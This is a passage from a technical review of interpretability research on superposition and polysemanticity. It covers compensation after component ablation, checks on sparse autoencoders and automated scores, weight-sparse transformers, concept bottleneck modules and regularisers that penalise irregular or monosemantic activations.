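The three smaller models slightly more than made up for the damage, while in the larger ones more than half of it remained. One reason is that Pythia-410M normally suppresses the correct name by about 1.1 logits, so it can recover a lot by suppressing the name less. Pythia-12B suppresses it by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and correct this later, but their evidence is correlational.

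The backup heads still help in the largest model. Preventing them from responding raised its loss by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all its undamaged heads, apart from the suppressing ones, was only 0.07. Some heads may be cancelling the help from others, but the researchers have not tested this.

Quantising the retrieval heads to 4 bits produced a similar trend. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, and from 41 percent in the smallest OPT model tested to 98 percent in the largest. The rise in Pythia was uneven, and randomly pruning heads produced no steady trend with size.

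When researchers remove part of a model to find out what it does, compensation hides that part's importance. The larger models are easier to study in this respect, but they also have more retrieval heads to explain. Retrieval heads make up 27 percent of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 26 percent of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B.

These counts also look very different from Venkatesh's, where three removals were enough to break Pythia-6.9B on the same kind of task. This is partly because the model preferred the correct name by only 0.55 logits on Venkatesh's sentences, compared with 3.95 on those of Gupta and colleagues. Destroying 80 percent of such a small preference takes much less damage, so a circuit can seem small because the model was barely doing the task.

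The study measures compensation rather than overlap. Crowded features might make a larger model more sensitive to rounding errors in its weights, but Gupta and colleagues matched the initial damage across sizes, so their comparison does not test this. They cite a study by Duan in which 7-bit quantisation degraded 18.7 percent of the active dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B while the model's predictions improved slightly. Repeating that measurement at several model sizes would come closer to testing overlap.

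### Size, data and capability

Newer models are usually larger, trained on more data and more capable than older ones, so comparing an old model with a new one cannot isolate the effect of size. The studies above, and one that varies a model's shape, control for different things.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues | size, general capability | data, number of training tokens |
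| Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues | size, general capability | data, number of tokens, near-perfect accuracy on the task |
| Pythia and Qwen2.5, Venkatesh | attention design, data, training recipe | tasks, approximate size |
| Four small models, Griffiths and Musolesi | size, capability, some training settings | text used for training |

Models trained on the same data can still differ in how well trained they are. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 per parameter for Pythia-410M and 25 for Pythia-12B. Some of the differences between them could therefore reflect how far each had progressed in training. The checkpoint studies come closest to varying the amount of data at a fixed model size, but capability also rises with the data in those studies. The training objective matters too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026),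 models trained to be interpretable scored better on interpretability measures as computation increased.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, varied capability while holding size fixed. They trained language models with 152 combinations of depth and width across twelve model sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. For each model, they measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input and how similarly it responds to changes in different parts of the input. They combined the two measurements into a single number, *F*.

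At every size from 10 million parameters up, models with lower loss had lower *F*, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, there was almost no relationship. So among the larger of these small models, those that performed better for their size had weaker or less overlapping responses. This is some evidence that capability itself does not require a more tangled model. But *F* combines strength with overlap and does not count features, so a better model could have a lower *F* and still store more features.

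The experiments also suggest that the best width grows more slowly than the best depth. The best depth increased roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width would increase roughly as the power 0.27. A model with ten times as many parameters would be about 2.9 times as deep but only 1.9 times as wide. If interference is inversely proportional to width, it would fall by a little less than half for a fixed set of features.

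## Checks on the measuring tools

Most of the evidence about large models comes from counts of mixed neurons, fitted dictionaries or automated interpretability scores. Any of these can make a network look more disordered than it is, or make order that existed before training look like a result of training.

### Words with two meanings

A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may just detect the word "bank", which is a single feature, even though the neuron looks polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tests how much apparent mixing arises this way. The study used 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two meanings, from texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. It recorded the activations of feed-forward neurons at the chosen word and measured how similar they were between pairs of sentences. There were four kinds of pair, illustrated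 here with "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | "bank" (lender) and "foot" |

If the neurons mainly represented meaning, those for "bank" in the financial sense should overlap more with those for "lender" than with those for "bank" in the river sense. The study found the opposite in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

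If sharing a word adds *a* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *b*, the study's main measure is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). It fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so the word form accounts for about 87 percent of the combined effect in the first layer and about 65 percent in the last. The measure is already 0.71 for GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so much of the overlap seems to come from the input. The network then reduces the overlap as it computes the meaning.

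The researchers classified each neuron by comparing its average activation for the two meanings of "bank", relative to its usual variation. If five neurons respond to both kinds of bank, a standard count treats all five as evidence of superposition. But if four of them respond equally strongly to both meanings, those four probably detect the word, and only the fifth needs another explanation. Interventions support the distinction. Replacing the activations of the finance-selective neurons with their averages made the model worse at predicting text about financial banks but not about riverbanks. Doing the same to neurons that didn't distinguish the meanings had little effect on either.

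When the researchers adjusted GPT-2's polysemanticity scores for word form, they reclassified 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons on average. They call this a conservative lower bound, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained. Although about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated apparently polysemantic neurons shared a word form, that figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words.

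Dictionaries have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the sparse-autoencoder features active for these words did not separate the two meanings, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One feature failed to separate the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. Its automated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The study interprets this feature as encoding word form, but it responds to too many words to identify any one of them. It may be genuinely mixed, or it may represent a general property that nobody has recognised.

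### Neurons compared with dictionaries

Researchers often use dictionaries because they expect a computation to involve too many neurons to trace. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how many units the model needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are".

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this choice and took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they replaced every other unit's activation with its average and calculated what fraction of the preference for the correct verb remained. This should be close to 1. To test completeness, they replaced only the circuit's activations, which should bring the fraction close to 0. By their definition, a representation is sparse if a small circuit passes both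 tests.

Two changes made neurons about as sparse as dictionary features. The first was to use the activations of the actual neurons in a feed-forward block. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the block's output to the residual stream, which is the activations multiplied by a matrix. The block applies no nonlinear function to each coordinate of this output, so the output has no privileged basis. Switching to the actual neurons made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

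The second change was RelP, a better way to estimate each unit's effect. The usual method averages gradients over several intermediate activation values and can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constant for a given input, so it needs only one backward pass. With RelP, a circuit of roughly 100 to 200 of the model's about 459,000 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. Neurons were also competitive with dictionaries in tests on two Gemma-2 models.

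*Scaling Monosemanticity* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared 100 random dictionary features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another Claude model wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Of the features they checked for correlation with neurons, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

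Both findings can hold because a small circuit need not consist of readable neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and Portuguese. In a test that uses only short English sentences about agreement, only the first meaning matters, and the neuron counts as one useful unit. Someone who examines its activations on ordinary text will find all three. Low correlations are also compatible with small circuits. If a feature is the sum of twelve independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is only about 0.29, yet those twelve neurons are enough to represent it.

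The studies also selected their neurons differently. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama's chat version answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that these neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but it doesn't measure how readable a typical neuron is. In the vision experiments, too, people did better with dictionary directions than with neurons.

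A small circuit is therefore weak evidence against superposition, but it does mean that some of the apparent complexity of language-model circuits came from measuring the wrong coordinates with an imprecise method.

### Dictionaries that mix features

A dictionary can be polysemantic even if the network it describes is not. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) explains this as a trade-off between three quantities. The rate is the average number of dictionary entries active at once, and the distortion is the squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity measures how far each entry's direction is from the nearest true concept. It is 0 for an entry that matches one concept and 1/2 for an equal mixture of two perpendicular ones.

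For example, a dictionary with only two entries might have to represent three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept appears on 10 percent of inputs, and A and B appear together on 8 percent. If both entries are pure, meaning each represents a single concept, one concept is left out and the average error is 0.10. If one entry represents A and B combined and the other represents C, errors occur only when A or B appears without the other. This happens on 4 percent of inputs, so the average error is 0.04. In general, a combined entry for A and B does better than a pure entry for B if B appears with A more often than without it.

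Adding more entries to a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to combine features. Sparse autoencoders limit or penalise the number of active entries, and one combined entry can replace two separate ones. In a small simulation, a dictionary that started out nearly monosemantic became polysemantic during training as its reconstruction error fell.

The calculation assumes that the true concepts have perpendicular directions, so the network has no superposition. The mixing comes entirely from the dictionary's objective and is optimal for the dictionary, but this doesn't show whether the network's code is optimal, transient or accidental. The model is highly simplified, with concepts that are either present or absent, so it can't predict how much mixing to expect in a real dictionary.

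A fixed limit on how many dictionary entries can be active at once could create a false trend during a model's training. If the model learns more features and more of them are active together, the limit more strongly favors entries that combine them. The entries could then become more mixed even if the model's own features stayed equally separate.

Dictionaries also miss features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct target for how many should be active at once. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features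 and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A feature that seems to emerge at some checkpoint may therefore have existed earlier but been too weak or too rare for the dictionary to find.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

If a score measures what training has produced, it should be much lower for a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models, to the same models before training, and to copies with weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so the input carried no consistent information.

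A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

A random network can score well because its input already has structure. Text consists of recognisable words, most of which are rare. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives another sum of a few directions, with the same strengths. A dictionary can therefore find a feature for a single word in a network that has learned nothing, and that feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they could not tell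 which effect matters more.

The trained and random features still differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score doesn't establish that dictionaries find something meaningful in trained models. They don't claim that dictionaries find nothing meaningful there.

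Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar control to the dictionary instead of the network. They fitted autoencoders to a trained model but kept each entry's direction close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The interpretability score was about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. This restriction leaves room for learning, because a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that start. The autoencoder could also learn when each entry should be active, which is what the score tests. When the researchers instead froze the weights that determine this at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

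These results mean that we can learn almost nothing from a score that stays flat over training. A model could replace all its single-word features with abstract ones while its average score stayed the same. A falling score is also ambiguous, as it was for the ResNet-50, because abstract features may be harder to explain even if they are no more mixed.

Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size for the random networks as well as the trained ones, so a higher score in a larger model does not by itself show that training gave it clearer features.

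Mencattini and colleagues raise a further doubt about automated scores. Their theory predicts that dictionaries with both lower rate and lower distortion tend to be more polysemantic. Among one type of autoencoder fitted to Gemma, such dictionaries were less polysemantic by the automated score in 89 percent of comparisons. However, the theory describes the best possible dictionaries, and a badly trained one can be worse on all three measures, so this is weaker evidence against the scores than the random-network test.

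### Controls for studies of training

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every interpretability finding against a system that lacks the proposed mechanism. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In a study of training, the most important comparison is with a randomised copy of the network at each checkpoint. The untrained network alone is not enough because the size of the weights changes during training. Heap and colleagues found that copies whose random weights matched the trained weights in size resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained network did. Researchers should therefore track the difference in score between each checkpoint and its random copy, as well as the raw score.

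Other comparisons can narrow down the cause of a change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting only one block of the network, which would show whether a result depends on what that block has learned. It also suggests applying a random rotation to a representation. If neurons become harder to read during training but dictionary directions do not, and a rotation changes the neuron scores less and less, the features have probably become less aligned with individual neurons. They do not necessarily overlap more.

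The dictionaries need their own controls. Researchers who fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint have to match the features afterwards, and *TopK Language Models* (2025) points out that even extra alignment steps don't guarantee that the features will line up. A shared crosscoder avoids the matching, but including the earliest checkpoints can make features appear to fade. A convincing study would repeat the fit with different random starts, dictionary sizes and sets of checkpoints. It would also compare checkpoints with similar reconstruction error and numbers of active entries, because a change in either could alter how much the dictionary mixes features.

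A single readability score is not enough either. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* notes that the usual procedure makes it hard to separate the quality of a written explanation from the interpretability of the feature. Human tests on samples from early and late checkpoints and a separate measure of abstraction, such as the spread over tokens, would help. For language models, the test sentences should also vary word form and meaning independently. Repeating the analysis on several training runs would give an uncertainty range for the trend.

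Finally, researchers should test the method on cases where they know the answer. They could generate one series of artificial checkpoints in which the features stay the same but overlap more over time, and another in which the features become more complex without overlapping more. A suitable method should detect rising overlap in the first series but not in the second.

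## Training for interpretability: what it costs in performance

Another way to test whether hard-to-read codes are optimal is to stop networks from learning them. A network that has to use a readable code should perform worse if hard-to-read codes are optimal, but about as well, and might even do better, if they are accidents or a passing stage. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, those with more readable codes had a slightly higher loss only when neurons were scarce.

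The test is harder to interpret in language models, because the available methods change more than readability. A limit on the number of weights removes capacity that even a perfectly readable network would use, and a penalty on activations may help a network for reasons unrelated to readability. The disadvantage of a readable model may also be a higher loss, more computation to reach the same loss, or more engineering work to build it.

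### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections and cannot easily spread a concept over many parts of the network. They trained the models on Python code, and most of the models had eight layers.

Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps is the same for every matrix and shrinks gradually over the first half of training. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations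 at many points in the network.

They measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The algorithm learns which nodes to switch off by minimising the task error plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. The activation of a switched-off node is fixed at its average. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

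The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges in total, so the circuit accounts for a fair amount of what they do.

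A circuit that tracks nested lists was harder to separate, because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Understanding it still allowed a correct prediction. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause an error. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same method in a less readable form, although a shared weakness doesn't prove this.

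### Sparsity, width and loss

When Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser without changing the model's total size, the circuits became smaller and the pretraining loss rose. We would expect this trade-off if hard-to-interpret representations were optimal. But removing weights would also harm a network whose representations were already easy to interpret, so we can't attribute the whole increase in loss to the gain in interpretability.

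When the model was made wider with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, both the loss and the circuit size fell. The wider model had no more connections, but it could spread them over more neurons. This is what we would expect if networks share neurons between features because neurons are scarce. It also suggests that a wide enough network can be readable without having a higher loss.

Even in these models, circuits for the more complex tasks often spread a concept over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while typical sparse autoencoders have millions. Testing this would take much larger models, and the researchers have found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero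 weights.

Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. For these models, this is evidence against the transient answer, under which longer training should make circuits cleaner.

Whether sparsity makes a model more readable also depends on what readable means. A node that is only on or off is easier to explain than one whose strength carries information. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues allowed each node in a circuit only two activation values, to see whether it works as an on/off signal. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits, but these generally worked less well under this restriction.

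### Doubts about the pruned circuits

The 16-fold difference depends on the pruning algorithm. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

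Drori then ran the algorithm on an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed a circuit of about 10 nodes. So the algorithm can build a small circuit for a task that the model never learned.

Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the model they come from. In one task, a sentence says that one person did something and a second person urged "him" or "her", and the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first person. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by looking only at the second name and choosing the other gender. When both people had the same gender, many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. The full model was right 81 percent of the time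 even on these sentences, so it could not have relied on this shortcut.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse and dense models the same way, so the flaw affects both, but nobody has shown that it affects them equally. Drori also set inactive nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

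### Reading one weight at a time

One can test when a single weight matters without using tasks or pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, ran the model on a sample of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules describing those places, each as a short program. For one weight in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the winning rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

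To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule held. A rule passed only if this undid at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent. They rejected rules that held at more than half of all positions, because a rule that always holds would meet both thresholds without explaining anything. They then repeated the test on ten samples of new text.

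| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, but only about 2 percent of the sparse model's weights are nonzero. Of every 1,000 weights in the dense model, about 15 pass the test and 985 do not. In the sparse model, 1,000 positions hold about 20 nonzero weights, of which 2 pass and 18 do not. The dense model therefore has more readable weights, but they are scattered among far more unexplained ones, so sparse training helps here mainly by reducing the number of weights to explain.

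The percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Single weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and they can refer only to particular tokens nearby, so a weight that responds to the meaning of a passage would fail.

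Looking only at whole neurons would miss some of the detail. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and a person might label it "digits". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for its nine input weights, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### A module made of labelled concepts

Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models, leaves the transformer dense and adds a readable stage at the end. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company collected tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label passages with these concepts. It then applied the annotator to over a trillion tokens.

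The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head. It rewrites the hidden state as

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*,

where *k* is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, *u* is a sum of directions for further concepts that the module learns without labels, and *ε* is whatever remains. The output head is linear, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into a contribution from each part. Additional training losses reward the module for detecting the labelled concepts, keeping *k* and *u* independent, and making *ε* small.

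The team trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, with and without the module. The experiments covered three orders of magnitude of compute. For each type of model, they fitted the loss as

*L*(*P*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

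They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents rather than a penalty that grows with size. The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but a fixed shift in an exponent makes the difference in loss change with compute. In the next-token models, the best loss at a given compute budget was proportional to compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 24 percent without the module and 28 percent with it.

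The researchers attribute the steeper improvement to the smallest models. The module takes up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent of one with 8 billion, so it hampers small models much more than large ones. This effect probably also explains an odd result of the joint fit, in which *L*∞ is 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it. Taken literally, this would mean that the constraint improves the best achievable loss. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

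The fit for diffusion models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-parameter model, and the actual loss was 2.72. This comparison is a good test of the extrapolation, but it doesn't measure the module's effect on performance, because both numbers come from models with the module. Steerling-8B also came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those models also differ from it in data and architecture.

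A smaller experiment tested the cost more directly by removing *ε*, which forced all information to pass through the concepts. Capability dropped enough that the researchers kept *ε* in the final model. The transformer apparently needs some information for its predictions that does not fit into the concepts, even with the unlabelled ones available.

### Which measures improve with size or data

The team applied the same kind of fit to four measures of interpretability. All four improved with compute for both kinds of model, but size and data contributed differently.

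| Measure | Improves mainly with | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between *k* and *u* (lower is better) | parameters | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that comes from *k* and *u* | both | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between a concept's label and the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 | tokens | 3.97 | 3.77 |

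The predictions in the table come from the joint fit over parameters and tokens. Its prediction for the dependence between *k* and *u* was much too optimistic, while a fit that used only total compute predicted 2.16, which was too pessimistic.

Guide Labs concludes from the four trends that its models become easier to understand as they grow. But the measures cover only the module that the training imposes, so they don't show whether an ordinary network becomes more readable with size. The layers before the module are an ordinary transformer, and the measures don't test whether anyone can follow how those layers detect a concept.

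A high share for *k* and *u* also doesn't guarantee a readable prediction. Suppose *k* contributes 3 to a token's score, *u* contributes 4 and *ε* contributes 1. The share is then 0.875, close to the value for Steerling-8B, but concepts with a human label contribute only 0.375 of the total.

The module gives every concept its own direction, so nobody has to recover the directions after training. The paper states that this sidesteps superposition, which is true only in that sense, because the directions must still overlap. The module has three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, for a total of more than 130,000 directions, while a model of this size usually has a few thousand dimensions. The experiment therefore tests how much performance is lost by attaching names to directions, and its result is compatible with overlap being optimal.

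### A penalty for irregular activations

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard et al., 2026) introduces unified factored organisers (UFOs) in response to the fractured, entangled representations that Kumar and colleagues found in networks trained to draw a skull. Sheppard and colleagues assume that a good representation is regular enough for a small second network to compress.

The second network is an autoencoder. It squeezes the main network's activations through a bottleneck of two to four numbers and tries to rebuild them. The main network then trains on

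total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error,

so it has to do its task with activations that the autoencoder can compress. It can't reduce the error by making all its activations small, because the method first rescales them to a standard size.

The autoencoder learns only from the examples it already rebuilds best, and in most experiments their share falls to 10 percent. If it learned to rebuild every activation, it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them. One version of the method compresses each neuron's activations across many inputs, and the other compresses a whole layer's activations on a single input. Both can also work on attention weights.

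Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the butterfly from Picbreeder. More of the neuron images were symmetrical or showed the main shape with the penalty than without it. However, both penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged regularity by eye, showed successful examples and found that the result depended on the random start.

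Their second experiment used division modulo 97, another task that small transformers grok. They trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and repeated each setting with eight random starts. With weight decay alone, the median network reached 99 percent accuracy on the other half after 98,000 steps. The best UFO, which compressed individual attention weights across problems, reduced this to 8,000 steps, about a twelfth as many, and all eight runs succeeded.

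Without weight decay, the same penalty reduced the median number of steps to generalise from 1,255,000 to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never generalised. A version that compressed individual neurons failed to generalise in seven of eight runs. All eight runs without the penalty eventually generalised, so the wrong kind of pressure towards regularity can prevent a network from finding the general solution.

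The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned each UFO by trial and error but kept weight decay at 0.03, a value at which the baseline generalises reliably in about 100,000 steps. In Xu's experiments on similar tasks, the delay before generalisation was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, so a stronger decay might have reduced the speed-up.

Some of the benefit also came from compression alone. An autoencoder with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about the transformer, still made generalisation 2.4 to 3 times faster in the version that compresses a whole layer at once. Autoencoders that learned selectively sped up generalisation more in every version.

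The division results fit the view that hard-to-interpret representations are transient, because the penalty makes training reach sooner a general solution that it would have reached anyway. However, the experiments did not test whether people could understand the penalised transformer more easily than an ordinary one that had also generalised.

### Should training discourage monosemantic neurons?

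Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, which are easier to interpret. They build on Gurnee and colleagues' finding that switching off a neuron for French does much less damage in a larger Pythia model. They argue that if making a model larger reduces monosemanticity and improves performance, reducing monosemanticity directly during training might improve performance too.

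That step is weak. If the larger model simply has more neurons for French, monosemanticity has not declined. Even if it had, the decline could be a side effect of size rather than a cause of better performance.

To find monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues use the score

φ = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²,

where *z* is the neuron's current activation, *z̄* is its average so far and *S*² is its variance. An activation five standard deviations from the average scores 25. The score is cheap to calculate and needs no list of features, but it measures how unusual an activation is and not how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron that responded strongly to both French and chemical formulas would also score highly if both were rare.

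Their method makes such a neuron respond less strongly and makes later layers depend on it less. They report that it performs well with several kinds of network on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. The gains could come from the reduced dependence, since a network that cannot rely on any single neuron may be more robust whether or not its neurons have several meanings.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It studies direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Penalising correlated activations made activations more varied, widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers, and improved alignment performance on three datasets. The paper also finds no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size, which undercuts Wang and colleagues' premise.

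Neurons can also be uncorrelated without being monosemantic. If two independent features have equal variance, rotating their directions by 45 degrees leaves the two neurons uncorrelated but makes each respond to both features, so a polysemantic code could fully satisfy the penalty.

| | Wang and colleagues | *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | language, image and physics tasks | fine-tuning of language models on preferences |
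| Stand-in for monosemanticity | rare, extreme activations of one neuron | low correlation between activations |
| Change to training | reduces those activations and the reliance on them | penalises correlation |
| Reported effect | better performance with less of it | better performance with more of it |

Both sets of results can be correct, because a network could have fewer extreme activations and less correlation at the same time. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same model and task and count the features per neuron directly. They would also need a control that regularises the network equally strongly without changing the number of features per neuron.

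### Loss, compute and engineering

Of the three penalties, only a higher loss directly tests whether interpretable representations are inherently worse, and only if model size and training data stay the same. Few experiments on language models meet this condition. Sheppard and colleagues cite one that comes close, in which Lai and Heimersheim trained a small transformer together with sparse autoencoders to make its activations easier to split into features. The transformer's loss improved slightly.

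Weight-sparse models need the most extra compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. Much of this gap comes from hardware and training methods rather than from the representations. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the units built for dense matrices and about 60 trillion on its other units, which handle scattered weights better. Training also spends compute on updates for all the weights that end up at zero, and on many neurons that stop responding to any input.

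Better algorithms could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that they can never match dense ones, even on specialised hardware. In an online comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model in return for clean circuits.

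Whether a code is optimal still depends partly on compute, because every developer has a limited budget. A wide sparse network and a narrower dense one can reach the same loss, so loss alone does not show that the mixed code is better. On a fixed compute budget, however, the dense network performs much better. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' point that networks are usually limited more by computation than by the number of neurons.

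The added compute is much smaller for the concept module, whose share of the parameters falls as models grow. For UFOs it is unclear, because the 12-fold saving counts only the transformer's training steps, not the work of training the autoencoder at each step. The fastest version also needs a fixed place in the autoencoder's input for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for ordinary text.

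Engineering effort is the hardest to compare. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings for each model and task, or more than 5,000 per model across all 20 tasks. They then explained three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. Guide Labs had to build its concept library and annotator before training anything, but it can reuse both for later models.
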